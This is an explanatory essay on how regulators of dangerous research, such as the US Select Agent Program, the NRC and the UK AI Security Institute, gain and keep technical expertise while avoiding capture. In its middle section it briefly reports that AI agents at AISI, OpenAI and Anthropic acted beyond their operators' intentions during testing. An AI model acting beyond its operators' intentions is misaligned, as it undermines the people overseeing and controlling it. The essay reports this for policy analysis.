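# Building in-house technical expertise in regulators of research hazards

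## Why regulators of dangerous research need their own experts

A research hazard is a danger that research creates for people who take no part in it. For example, a pathogen can escape from the laboratory studying it, or an AI model can turn out to be able to break into computer networks its developers never meant it to reach. Governments have assigned agencies to inspect such research or test what it produces, but the people best able to judge a hazardous experiment are usually the ones who want to run it. They designed it, know the equipment, and have seen similar work go wrong. An agency without its own experts has to rely on their judgment of the danger.

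Britain faced a simpler version of the problem during the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026). In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, at first with four people for thousands of mills. That was too few, but anyone who walked into a mill could see a child working at a machine. An inspector who walks into a pathogen laboratory sees freezers, cabinets and people in protective suits, but little of what makes the work safe or unsafe.

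Collecting the researchers' own safety reports is also not enough. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the case for a state body to test AI models, acknowledged that developers may do safety research themselves but found "no common standard in quality or consistency" in it. An official who cannot follow the work cannot tell a careful safety report from a careless one.

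### What an inspector has to know

The agency needs enough technical knowledge to notice what a working specialist would, including what is missing from the paperwork. Suppose a laboratory irradiates anthrax spores to kill them so that it can ship them to colleagues as harmless material. The file holds a signed protocol, a record of the dose and a certificate reporting no growth in the test sample. An inspector with a checklist would find every document in place, but a microbiologist would also want to know how much of the batch the technicians tested and how long they waited before reading the plates, which the file may not contain. Both figures matter because a small sample can miss a few survivors and damaged spores can recover slowly.

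Does a person have to be a microbiologist to ask those questions? The most useful answer comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, whose theory of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* distinguishes being able to do specialist work from being able to talk about it with specialists. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. A 2008 American Scientist review of their later book on the subject gives the definition as enough skill and tacit knowledge (the part of a skill that nobody can fully write down) to take a full part in an activity, with performing experiments as the model case. The technician in the anthrax laboratory who can grow the spores, kill them and read the plates has contributory expertise.

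Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss and question specialist work fluently without being able to do it. Collins spent some thirty years studying the physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, and one day at lunch he noticed that he was conversing seamlessly with them, although he had not studied physics since school. He could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus. "They are never going to give me a job," he told Physics World, but a listener would have struggled to tell him from a physicist. An inspector with the same fluency in microbiology might never have handled a spore, but would still think to ask about the size of the sample and notice an evasive answer.

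Collins and Evans hold that this fluency is what matters for tasks such as peer review, which resembles a regulator's work. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* disputes this, arguing that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist perfectly fluent in the field's language, because the physicist has done physics and knows how to handle instruments and data. Collins and Evans call experience carried over from a neighbouring field "referred expertise", but the article criticises them for leaving the idea undeveloped. The objection is a strong one for regulators, because no agency can employ a practising specialist in every organism or every kind of model. In practice, an agency chooses between fluent generalists and people who once did similar research. Someone who has watched an experiment fail is probably better at noticing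 what a file leaves out. That person still needs fluency in the particular specialty, because experience with one organism does not teach someone what to ask about another.

Neither kind of expertise comes from reading alone. According to Collins (2016), people acquire expertise through socialisation within expert communities, by spending time with those who already have it. This creates the central problem for an agency, because most experts in a hazardous field work for the organisations the agency oversees.

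### Three agencies

The Federal Select Agent Program inspects American laboratories that hold select agents, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession and use US law restricts because they are dangerous. The Department of Health and Human Services, through its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) put the number of laboratories holding select agents at 276 and found that the programme still had gaps in its workforce and training.

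The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civil nuclear sites in the United States. Its distinctive tool is the resident inspector, an employee stationed full-time at a licensed site. In 2022 it had about 150 of them, with at least two at every nuclear power plant.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities before and after their release. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories.

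The NRC differs from the other regulators discussed here because it mainly oversees power plants, not research. A reactor runs to a fixed design for decades and its operators try to keep its operation routine, whereas researchers run experiments because they are unsure of the results. The NRC's record is therefore a weak guide to keeping up with a changing field, but a much better guide to how inspectors can work every day beside the people they inspect without coming to think like them. The NRC has kept inspectors on site since 1978, under explicit rules about how long they may stay and how they should deal with plant employees. That is long enough for the method's weaknesses to have become apparent, and few bodies that oversee research have tried anything similar for as long.

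### Routes to expertise, and the risks of capture and staleness

An agency can train its own recruits, hire people who have done the work elsewhere, borrow them, station inspectors on site, or do research in-house. Borrowing usually means secondment, a temporary posting after which the person normally returns to their employer. Most agencies mix these routes. Some NRC resident inspectors served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the nuclear industry, and others came straight from college. The agency trains them, puts them before a qualification board, and then posts them to a plant.

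Doing research in-house is the surest way to keep contributory expertise, because staff keep practising their skills. But it can also make the agency a source of the hazard it oversees. *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 2026 statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), listed AISI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions during tests and development work. AISI stopped the relevant activity, investigated and began tightening its test environments. The Select Agent Program has an older version of this problem. Both of its parent bodies own laboratories that the programme inspects, and GAO concluded that it was not structurally independent of everyone it oversaw.

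Whichever route it takes, an agency risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates or to share their assumptions. Officials may serve those interests in return for favours or in the hope of them, but they can come to share the assumptions without any dishonesty. An inspector who learns the trade from operators also learns what operators regard as normal, and may stop noticing a bad habit because everyone competent has it. Much of the suspicion falls on the revolving door, the movement of staff in either direction between a regulator and the organisations it regulates. The hope of an industry job might make officials lenient, or it might equally push them to build and display skill. Only evidence of how officials behave can show which it does.

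Similar worries arise about public bodies that are not regulators. ARIA, for example, is a state agency that funds research. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that ARIA's chair planned to keep that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic, which she called "a clear conflict of interest".

The other standing risk is that specialists' knowledge goes out of date once they leave the work. This happens much faster in some fields, such as frontier AI, than in others, such as reactor engineering. Narayan told Parliament that, by AISI's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At the five-month rate, a specialist who stopped following the field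 for eighteen months would underestimate the length of these tasks by a factor of about twelve.

### Experience against distance

The remedies for capture and for staleness interfere with each other, and both reduce experience. An inspector who stays at one site for years learns things that aren't in any manual, such as which alarms the staff ignore, which repair keeps recurring, and who will speak frankly on a night shift. Over the same years the inspector also makes friends, gets used to local practices, and grants approvals that a harsh finding would later call into question. Rotating inspectors restores their distance from the staff, and a replacement who recently worked in the field may have more current knowledge of it. But the regulator loses what each departing inspector had learned about the site, and the licensee's staff, who have stayed, are aware of that loss.

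The NRC tries to give its resident inspectors some familiarity with their plants and some distance from the staff. Residents usually live in the communities around their plants, but the agency discourages them from social activities involving plant employees and limits them to seven years at one site. If every resident served the full seven years and arrivals were evenly spread, the average resident would at any moment have three and a half years' experience of the plant. A three-year limit would cut that to eighteen months. Whether the extra distance is worth two years of lost familiarity depends on how quickly inspectors come to identify with the plant's staff and how long they take to become useful, and neither is easy to measure.

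People who call for more expertise often overlook this conflict. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on AI safety, urges the country to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its frontier AI capabilities. Retaining and refreshing are different policies. An agency that keeps its staff for a decade needs a way other than turnover to keep their knowledge current, and the obvious one is more contact with the companies.

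A regulator's ability to find experts who are independent of the organisations it examines depends partly on how many organisations do the work. There are several hundred pathogen laboratories, so an inspector can train in one and spend a career examining the others. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so the specialists who could update an agency's knowledge are likely to be current or recent colleagues of the people it has to examine. GAO treats independence and technical expertise as separate elements of effective oversight, and an agency in a field that small can easily lose independence as it gains expertise.

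### What AISI may demand of companies

AISI has a great deal of expertise but almost no legal power. No statute lets it demand a model for testing, require a company to report an incident, or stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in November 2026 that AISI "is not a regulator". AISI sees models before release because their developers agree to it, and the Committee warned that such cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

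The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the government later said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But when asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that most AI systems were best regulated at the point of use by existing regulators (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The House of Commons Library's *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) found that, as of October 2026, the government had still introduced no law on frontier developers. Ministers had new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

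Another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, may go further. The government tabled an amendment to it on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it far more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, as a power to inspect AI companies and make them test their models, backed by sanctions. On Smith's reading, the power could reach a developer whose model an energy company or data centre uses. On both accounts, the new powers would belong to the government, not to AISI. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

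Voluntary access has worked imperfectly, but better than a sceptic might expect. In 2024 MPs were worried by reports that AISI could not get some of the models that companies had promised it, according to Computer Weekly. But by late 2026 AISI had found that two OpenAI systems could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, grants that AISI's technical capacity is world-class and wants a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). But the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December 2026 that testing before release should not become a legal duty, because a country that legislated alone might lose access to the best models. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator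 were created, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

If those officials are right, AISI is vulnerable to capture even if its staff never move to or from industry. A company that dislikes AISI's findings can share less with it next time, and AISI's staff must know that. The hacking result suggests that this pressure has not stopped AISI from publishing alarming findings, but outsiders cannot see which requests it decided not to press.

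## Deciding which expertise to hold: inspectors of pathogen laboratories

The list of select agents had 66 entries in 2017, and a laboratory that holds any of them also has ventilation, waste treatment, alarms and computer records that can fail. Before hiring anyone, an agency has to decide which judgements its own staff must be able to make and which it can pay outsiders to help with.

It helps to start from the judgements themselves, because job titles such as "microbiologist" cover too much. For a laboratory that works with anthrax, the list might begin like this:

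| Judgement | Skill it needs | Hold or buy in |
|---|---|---|
| Can only approved people reach the freezers? | Physical security, record-keeping | Another public body could do it |
| Would the ventilation keep spores inside if a fan failed? | Ventilation engineering | Buy in the tests, but keep someone who can set them and read the results |
| Does the method for killing spores work on a whole batch? | Microbiology, with experience at the bench | Hold |
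| Does a new technique make the work more dangerous? | Current knowledge of the research | Ask outside scientists, but keep someone who knows when to ask |
| Is a fault serious enough to close the laboratory? | Law, plus enough of all the above | Hold |

The agency has to make the last judgement itself, because it will answer for it in court or before a legislature. Whether it should also make the others in-house depends on cost and how often it needs the skill.

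### Mapping what an agency needs to know

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, has turned this exercise into a procedure for nuclear regulators. Its *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)*, published in 2015, starts with the functions of each unit, such as licensing or inspection. Managers break these functions into tasks and rate the competence each task requires in 18 areas, which cover law and organisation, technical disciplines, regulatory practice, and personal skills such as analytical thinking. A rating of "basic" means general competence, "medium" means enough for routine cases, and "high" means enough for difficult ones. Most posts combine several tasks, and a post's required level in each area is the highest that any of its tasks requires.

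Suppose an inspector of pathogen laboratories must check locks, read the maintenance log for the ventilation, and judge whether the ventilation would still contain a pathogen after a fan failed. Checking locks requires no expertise in ventilation engineering, reading the log requires a basic level, and judging the effect of a failed fan requires a high level. The post therefore requires a high level, even if fans rarely fail, and averaging across the three tasks would understate this requirement.

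The inspector then rates their own competence without seeing the required levels, because seeing them could bias the answer. The manager also rates the inspector, and the two discuss any difference. If they settle on "basic", the gap is two steps, the largest in the IAEA's example. The method ignores surpluses, so an inspector's extra knowledge of locks doesn't offset a weakness in ventilation. Managers count how many people have each gap and rank the gaps by their importance to the agency's work. They also have to establish whether the agency lacks skill or people, since a training course won't help an agency whose only ventilation engineer is already fully booked. The IAEA considers it good practice to repeat the exercise every three years.

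An agency can fill some gaps by paying for outside help. The IAEA's *Managing Regulatory Body Competence*, from 2013, says that an agency doing this must remain an "intelligent customer", with staff who know enough to specify the work, choose and supervise the contractor, and interpret the results for regulatory purposes. The later guidance asks for at least one senior expert on the staff, well trained in the subject. In the ventilation example, the agency could hire a firm to measure airflow, but someone on its staff would have to know which failures to simulate and whether a pass on a calm day means much. In Collins and Evans's terms, the firm supplies the contributory expertise, and the agency needs at least interactional expertise of its own.

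The procedure relies on managers to know what a task requires, a weakness that better forms would not fix. An agency that has never employed a ventilation engineer may not realise how much there is to know about ventilation. The IAEA's sample tables show how easily a requirement can be left out. They mark technical disciplines as critical when an inspector interviews staff, watches work or reads records, but not when the inspector judges whether the facility is safe. Yet they mark the same disciplines as critical to that judgement for officials who review safety documents. The IAEA presents the tables as examples for each regulator to adjust. A regulator of pathogen laboratories would certainly have to adjust them, because whether a batch of spores is dead is an entirely technical question.

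### The Select Agent Program's inspectors in 2017

The Government Accountability Office's 2017 audit shows what happens when an agency fills only some of these gaps. Between July 2016 and October 2017, GAO compared the Select Agent Program with five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and enforcement authority. GAO staff read the programme's internal reviews and inspection data, and interviewed managers, inspectors and representatives of 18 registered laboratories. With the National Academy of Sciences, GAO also convened a two-day meeting of 18 experts in fields including microbiology, nuclear safety and airline safety. The assessment was qualitative and the laboratories were not a representative sample, so the audit is better evidence that a problem existed than of how common it was.

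The programme had few inspectors for its workload. CDC, which was responsible for 238 of the 276 laboratories, had 51 inspector posts in August 2017, seven of them vacant. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which runs the Agriculture Department's half of the programme, had 11 posts, up from seven in 2015. Together they had at most 55 inspectors, or about one for every five laboratories. A large laboratory could occupy up to ten inspectors for a couple of weeks, and inspectors also wrote the reports and processed laboratories' requests to change their registration. APHIS inspectors generally spent between half and three-quarters of their time travelling. In 2016, 27 per cent of CDC's inspection reports missed the programme's target of 30 business days, and the slowest took 224. One laboratory said it had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve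 a change that the research needed.

The vast majority of these inspectors had advanced degrees, including many doctorates in microbiology at CDC and in veterinary medicine at APHIS. Yet CDC inspectors said they needed more training to keep up with new laboratory techniques and equipment. APHIS officials said the same, and also listed decontamination and the engineering of laboratory buildings. A doctorate doesn't cover techniques developed after it was earned, and one in veterinary medicine is unlikely to cover engineering subjects such as air handling.

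Because APHIS had too few engineers, it had one of its security specialists also inspect ventilation systems, which keep select agents from escaping into the environment. GAO attributed this to workload. Since APHIS officials also wanted training in laboratory engineering, the agency seems to have been short of both staff and skill. It hired a facilities specialist in August 2017, during the audit.

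Inspectors also rarely got to conferences or outside courses, where they might have learned new techniques. Travel took up their time, and they had to compete for training money with CDC and APHIS scientists outside the programme. People presenting work got priority, and inspection seldom produces anything to present. The rule is sensible for a research institute, but it left out the staff who most needed to hear what other laboratories were doing. Letting inspectors do some research of their own would be one way to give them work to present.

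### Checking what is easy to check

Many of the experts and laboratory representatives objected to how inspectors spent their time on site. Inspectors counted vials and compared them with the inventory. They also checked that a "Rob" in one record matched a registered "Robert" in another. The experts doubted that counting vials did much even to prevent theft, because a thief could take a little from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, when they were first required to report them.

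The incidents that had made the news were failures of safety. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. A laboratory could make that mistake even if it locked every door and accounted for every vial. The fault lay in how it killed the bacteria and checked that they were dead. The programme did not verify laboratories' procedures, which it regarded as their own responsibility. Some of the experts thought this lack of attention might have contributed to the incidents of 2014 and 2015. New regulations in January 2017 added requirements for validating laboratories' methods for inactivating pathogens.

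Senior APHIS officials told GAO that an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock, but that it is harder to measure whether people are carrying out procedures safely. Inspectors with limited time on site also have an incentive to favour findings that nobody can dispute, such as a missing lock, because an inspector who doubts a procedure has to argue with the scientist who designed it and may lose. Unless someone corrects for this, inspection will drift towards whatever is easiest to verify, and the records will still make it look thorough.

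Lack of expertise was only part of the cause. Congress had built the programme in response to bioterrorism, and the APHIS officials said that they had a mandate to focus on security and feared losing that focus. Many of CDC's inspectors had doctorates in microbiology, and they counted vials too. Better microbiologists would have made little difference as long as inspectors had to follow a checklist that required counting vials in freezers. Still, the lack of expertise and the focus on security probably reinforce each other. Inspectors who are unsure of the science will prefer checks that do not depend on it, and inspectors who spend years on such checks get little practice in anything harder.

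Several laboratory representatives described the opposite error, saying that some inspectors had imposed their own idea of best practice as though the regulations required it. The programme's internal reviews found that inspectors differed in skill, approach and knowledge of the regulations. An inspector can have technical knowledge without knowing what the agency may lawfully demand, which is one reason the IAEA's scheme rates legal and technical competence separately.

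### When the experts work for the inspected agency

Scarce expertise also weakened the programme's main rule for keeping CDC from inspecting itself. In 2012 the two agencies agreed that APHIS would provide the lead inspector for inspections of CDC's own laboratories. CDC inspectors still took part because they were the ones who knew human pathogens. Some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they sometimes lacked the knowledge to carry out every part of an inspection and depended on CDC colleagues for it. The lead inspector could therefore be relying on CDC employees to judge whether CDC's work was safe.

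CDC had partly separated its inspectors from its laboratories. Since 2003 the inspectors had worked in an office that had no registered laboratories, so they did not answer to the managers of the laboratories they visited. But both groups still worked for CDC and shared its reputation. There were also signs of uneven treatment. The programme had referred various laboratories to the health department's inspector general, who can impose fines, after they failed to inactivate pathogens completely. It did not refer the department's own laboratories over two such incidents in 2014. From 2003 to 2016 it suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. The low federal count is weak evidence of favouritism, because it does not account for how serious the violations were at each kind of laboratory.

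Some breaches had a simpler cause. The agencies amended their agreement in 2015 so that CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories, but APHIS still led at least three of them because, its officials said, they had overlooked the amendment. A scheduling check can prevent that kind of mistake, but it cannot give APHIS an inspector who knows Ebola virus. APHIS could have hired specialists in human pathogens, but CDC was responsible for inspecting most of the laboratories where they would have been needed. A recusal rule works only if other experts can replace those with conflicts of interest.

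Inspectors sometimes asked CDC and APHIS scientists outside the programme about techniques or equipment they did not recognise. Officials considered this access one advantage of the programme's position, but said they had tried to limit it to avoid raising concerns about conflicts of interest. The programme was therefore trying to limit inspectors' access to these scientists while the inspectors were asking for more training.

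### How much the laboratories' approval counts for

Most of the laboratory representatives told GAO that inspectors generally had the expertise they needed, and that the inspections and reports were thorough and generally fair and accurate. The representatives were practising specialists who had watched the inspectors at work, and they complained freely about other things in the same interviews, so politeness is unlikely to explain the praise. But they were judging inspectors only on the inspections the programme carried out. An inspector can check an inventory competently without being able to judge whether an inactivation method works. A laboratory is also poorly placed to notice a danger that both its own staff and the inspectors have missed.

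When accidents are rare and a lapse usually does no harm, an absence of illness is weak evidence that inspectors would catch the next lapse. The programme's safety record is good for such dangerous material. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no reported illness or death among the public. But the anthrax shipments caused no infections either, and they went on for 12 years before anyone noticed.

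### What changed after the audit

GAO made 11 recommendations and later closed all of them as implemented. In December 2017 the two agencies adopted a joint procedure under which APHIS leads inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC leads inspections of APHIS's. Staff check that this rule is followed before and after each inspection. An outside review in March 2019 made eight further recommendations about independence. By September 2020 the programme had 12 joint training courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones, and it had assessed its workforce needs across both agencies.

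These changes address the organisational lapses better than the two deeper problems. The joint procedure settles who leads an inspection, which was never the main difficulty at CDC's laboratories. The other problem concerns risk. GAO had asked the programme to identify the most dangerous laboratory activities and direct inspections at them. GAO reports that the programme instead gave each laboratory two scores. One uses the registration form to reflect the laboratory's size and the agents it holds, and the other reflects past violations. Both are easy to calculate, but past violations depend on what earlier inspectors looked for. A laboratory with tidy records and an unsafe procedure that nobody has examined would get a good compliance score, and inspectors might visit it less often as a result.

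Reports now come out much faster. The Federal Select Agent Program's summary for 2025, published in June 2026, counts 164 final inspection reports, which took 19 business days on average. The programme issued every report on time from 2022 to 2024 and 88 per cent on time in 2025. Nineteen of the 20 late reports followed a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn. Faster reports help laboratories that are waiting to fix faults, but report times don't show whether inspectors found the right ones. The programme also has fewer laboratories to oversee, with 230 registered at the end of 2024. CDC and APHIS carried out 53 of that year's 196 inspections jointly, so they pool their inspectors' knowledge fairly often.

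The departments around the programme have shrunk. By February 2026 the health department had lost 17,406 jobs since the start of 2025 and the Agriculture Department 22,253, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety 'brain drain'* (2026). Those losses were roughly a fifth of the health department's jobs and nearly a quarter of the Agriculture Department's. Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say* (2025) reported that CDC itself had lost a quarter of its staff by October 2025, shortly before a judge temporarily halted some of the layoffs. These totals don't show how many of the few dozen select agent inspectors left. The best indirect evidence suggests that losses were not heavy, because the programme kept issuing its reports on time apart from the funding lapse. A single engineer or virologist could more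 easily have left without affecting the averages.

### How other countries divide the expertise

In Britain, by contrast, the regulator keeps the expertise to judge whether work is safe but leaves most security matters to another body. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an independent regulator, inspects laboratories through a specialist division for chemical, explosive and microbiological hazards. Its officials told GAO that inspectors are expected to be experts in biological safety and in British regulations. Inspectors can take questions about the science of a new or emerging pathogen to committees of outside experts. The National Counter Terrorism Security Office handles most security matters, and HSE helps to train its advisers.

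The division of labour affects what inspectors do on site. HSE officials had not found that strict inventory rules made laboratories safer, so its inspectors do not count vials at every visit. They sample a laboratory's safety measures and assess whether it could limit the consequences of an accident. HSE owns none of the laboratories it inspects, so its inspectors, unlike the CDC's, do not inspect their own agency's laboratories. HSE is also short of staff. In 2017 it had 434 high-containment laboratories to cover and could not visit them all each year, so it inspected those in the highest category at least annually and chose among the rest according to risk.

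GAO's account of HSE rests largely on what British officials and laboratories said about it, and GAO did not compare accident rates. Britain also arrived at this system through failures, with HSE beginning to oversee laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978 and taking over animal pathogens from the environment department after a laboratory released foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Still, the British case shows that American regulators chose to emphasize inventories, and that a regulator of similar laboratories could spend its inspectors' time differently.

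Canada's public health agency holds less of the expertise itself. It expects laboratory scientists to understand the dangers of their work, and its inspectors check that they have taken suitable precautions. Officials reason that laboratory staff are most at risk if something goes wrong. That gives staff a strong motive to avoid infecting themselves, but a weaker one to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders. For example, foot-and-mouth disease ruins farmers but hardly ever makes laboratory workers ill.

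In the Netherlands, each laboratory that works with genetically modified organisms has an accredited biological safety officer. Regulators check the officers' credentials, give them a two-day course on the law, and require relevant laboratory experience before accrediting them for more dangerous work. Unlike visiting inspectors, the officers are on site every day. But they work for the laboratory, and when GAO reviewed the system, their accreditation lasted indefinitely, with no further training required while they remained active. Dutch officials said they wanted to develop refresher training.

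### Who would staff an independent American body

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which paused US federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order required the White House science office to replace the existing oversight policy with one that had stronger independent oversight, audits and enforcement. Such a policy needs officials who know the current research well enough to predict what an experiment might produce, which is harder than judging whether a pathogen is on the select agent list.

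The Risky Research Review Act, a bill that Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2025, would give decisions about federal funding for high-risk research to a new Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would include scientists from outside government and specialists in biosafety and national security. This would put people with practitioner-level knowledge at the top of the organisation, where they would read research proposals. It would not provide inspectors for operating laboratories, and a board of that size could not cover every specialty without expert staff or outside advisers.

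A fully independent inspectorate would go further. Congress created an independent regulator for nuclear power in 1974, when it separated the NRC from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. A similar split for pathogens would end the arrangement in which CDC and APHIS run the programme that inspects their own laboratories. But the new body would probably have to recruit many of the same inspectors, because few other people have the experience. They would have the same gaps in their knowledge of engineering and new techniques, and would lose their easy access to CDC's scientists. Unless the new body had money for its own specialists, or a standing panel like Britain's, its inspectors would soon rely on CDC for advice about CDC's laboratories.

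## Hiring from industry and research laboratories

An independent pathogen inspectorate that did not rely on CDC for its science would have to recruit people who work in laboratories as inspectors. These recruits would already have contributory expertise. To hire them, an agency must have the legal authority to appoint them, pay them enough, make an offer before they accept another job, and give them a reason to want the work. AISI has found ways around most of these obstacles. Congress gave the NRC new hiring powers in 2024, but the agency has barely used them.

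### Pay

In May 2026, AISI staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A recruit who gave up $2 million a year would earn about 90% less at AISI. Companies often spread such packages over several years, so the annual gap may be smaller, but it is still very large.

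The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises technical jobs with a salary split into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". Its *Careers* page describes these as civil service terms and states that the allowance is ordinary pay, which staff can spend as they like. The split lowers AISI's pension contribution, which is 28.97 per cent of the base salary alone. If the allowance made up half of a £145,000 salary, AISI would contribute about £21,000 a year, compared with £42,000 if the whole sum counted as base salary. The allowance probably exists so that AISI can pay a machine-learning engineer more than the normal civil service grade permits without raising pay for the whole grade.

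AISI could afford to pay somewhat more. Its funding is £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, and 100 technical staff on the maximum salary would cost £14.5 million. But giving each of them a package of $2 million a year would cost about £150 million, more than twice its budget. Any raise AISI could afford would leave most of the pay gap, so it has to recruit people who will accept less than they could earn elsewhere.

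Shares make the pay gap even harder to close. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. At that valuation, $50,000 of its shares from early 2023 would be worth more than $11 million, before allowing for dilution from shares issued since. Pathogen regulators probably find hiring easier because they compete mostly with universities and public laboratories, which do not pay in shares.

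### Speed

AI specialists are used to starting a new job within a week of applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service. They are therefore unlikely to wait months for a government panel to meet. AISI asks applicants for technical posts to send a CV and a short statement, then gives them one or two skills tests, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding exercise. Two to four interviews follow, including one with AISI's leaders. These steps would still be hard to fit into a week, but the tests resemble the work, and AISI adjusts the process to the post and the candidate.

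The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the agency took an average of 148 days to go from identifying a vacancy to making an offer. The process had eight steps, and its length put the NRC 23rd out of 24 mid-sized federal agencies, according to FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*. The comparison with the AI companies is rough, because the NRC starts counting before anyone has applied and stops before the recruit arrives. The agency was also getting faster. In June 2025 it presented figures showing an average time to hire of 159 days in 2023 and 137 in 2024, with a goal of under 80 for 2025.

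A delay of that length would do more damage in a field that changes faster than reactor engineering. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would roughly double in the time an agency hiring at the NRC's pace took to fill one vacancy.

Some of the delay came from how the agency organised hiring. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Recruiting and Retention Activities* recommended better training for personnel staff and a better division of tasks between them and hiring managers. It also recommended that the agency plan to make more use of its exemption from the normal federal hiring rules. In January 2025 the NRC replied that an internal team and a contractor had been evaluating the hiring process since August 2024.

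### Legal authority

Most governments restrict how officials make appointments. British departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which stops ministers and managers from giving jobs to their friends. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from this rule if the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 AISI asked for exemptions. Its parent department argued that AISI had to grow quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government.

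The Commission responded with "Class Approvals". It approved a small number of appointments in advance, provided each fell within set limits on the type of role and how AISI recruited for it. For example, candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported how it was using the approvals, and the Commission was satisfied and raised the number of exceptions the department could make. The Commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

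The Civil Service Commission considers the pilot a success, but it helped to design it. Without open competition, an agency is also less likely to reach applicants its staff have never heard of. It will tend to find people through its staff's former colleagues, who in frontier AI work at a handful of companies. Technical interviews can test whether these candidates are good, but not whether better ones might have applied. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above, so outsiders learn less about how AISI fills ordinary research jobs.

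Nationality rules are another legal obstacle, but AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical recruits must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads AISI's red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. He came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

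Security vetting limits what some of these recruits can do. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role needs clearance, but AISI works with the intelligence agencies on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. A specialist who arrives from California might therefore be allowed to test a model but not to see the intelligence on who would misuse it.

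### Reasons to come

Some of AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", according to The Star. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. One reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination is important and under-resourced. A company can make its own models safer, but it is badly placed to coordinate its competitors.

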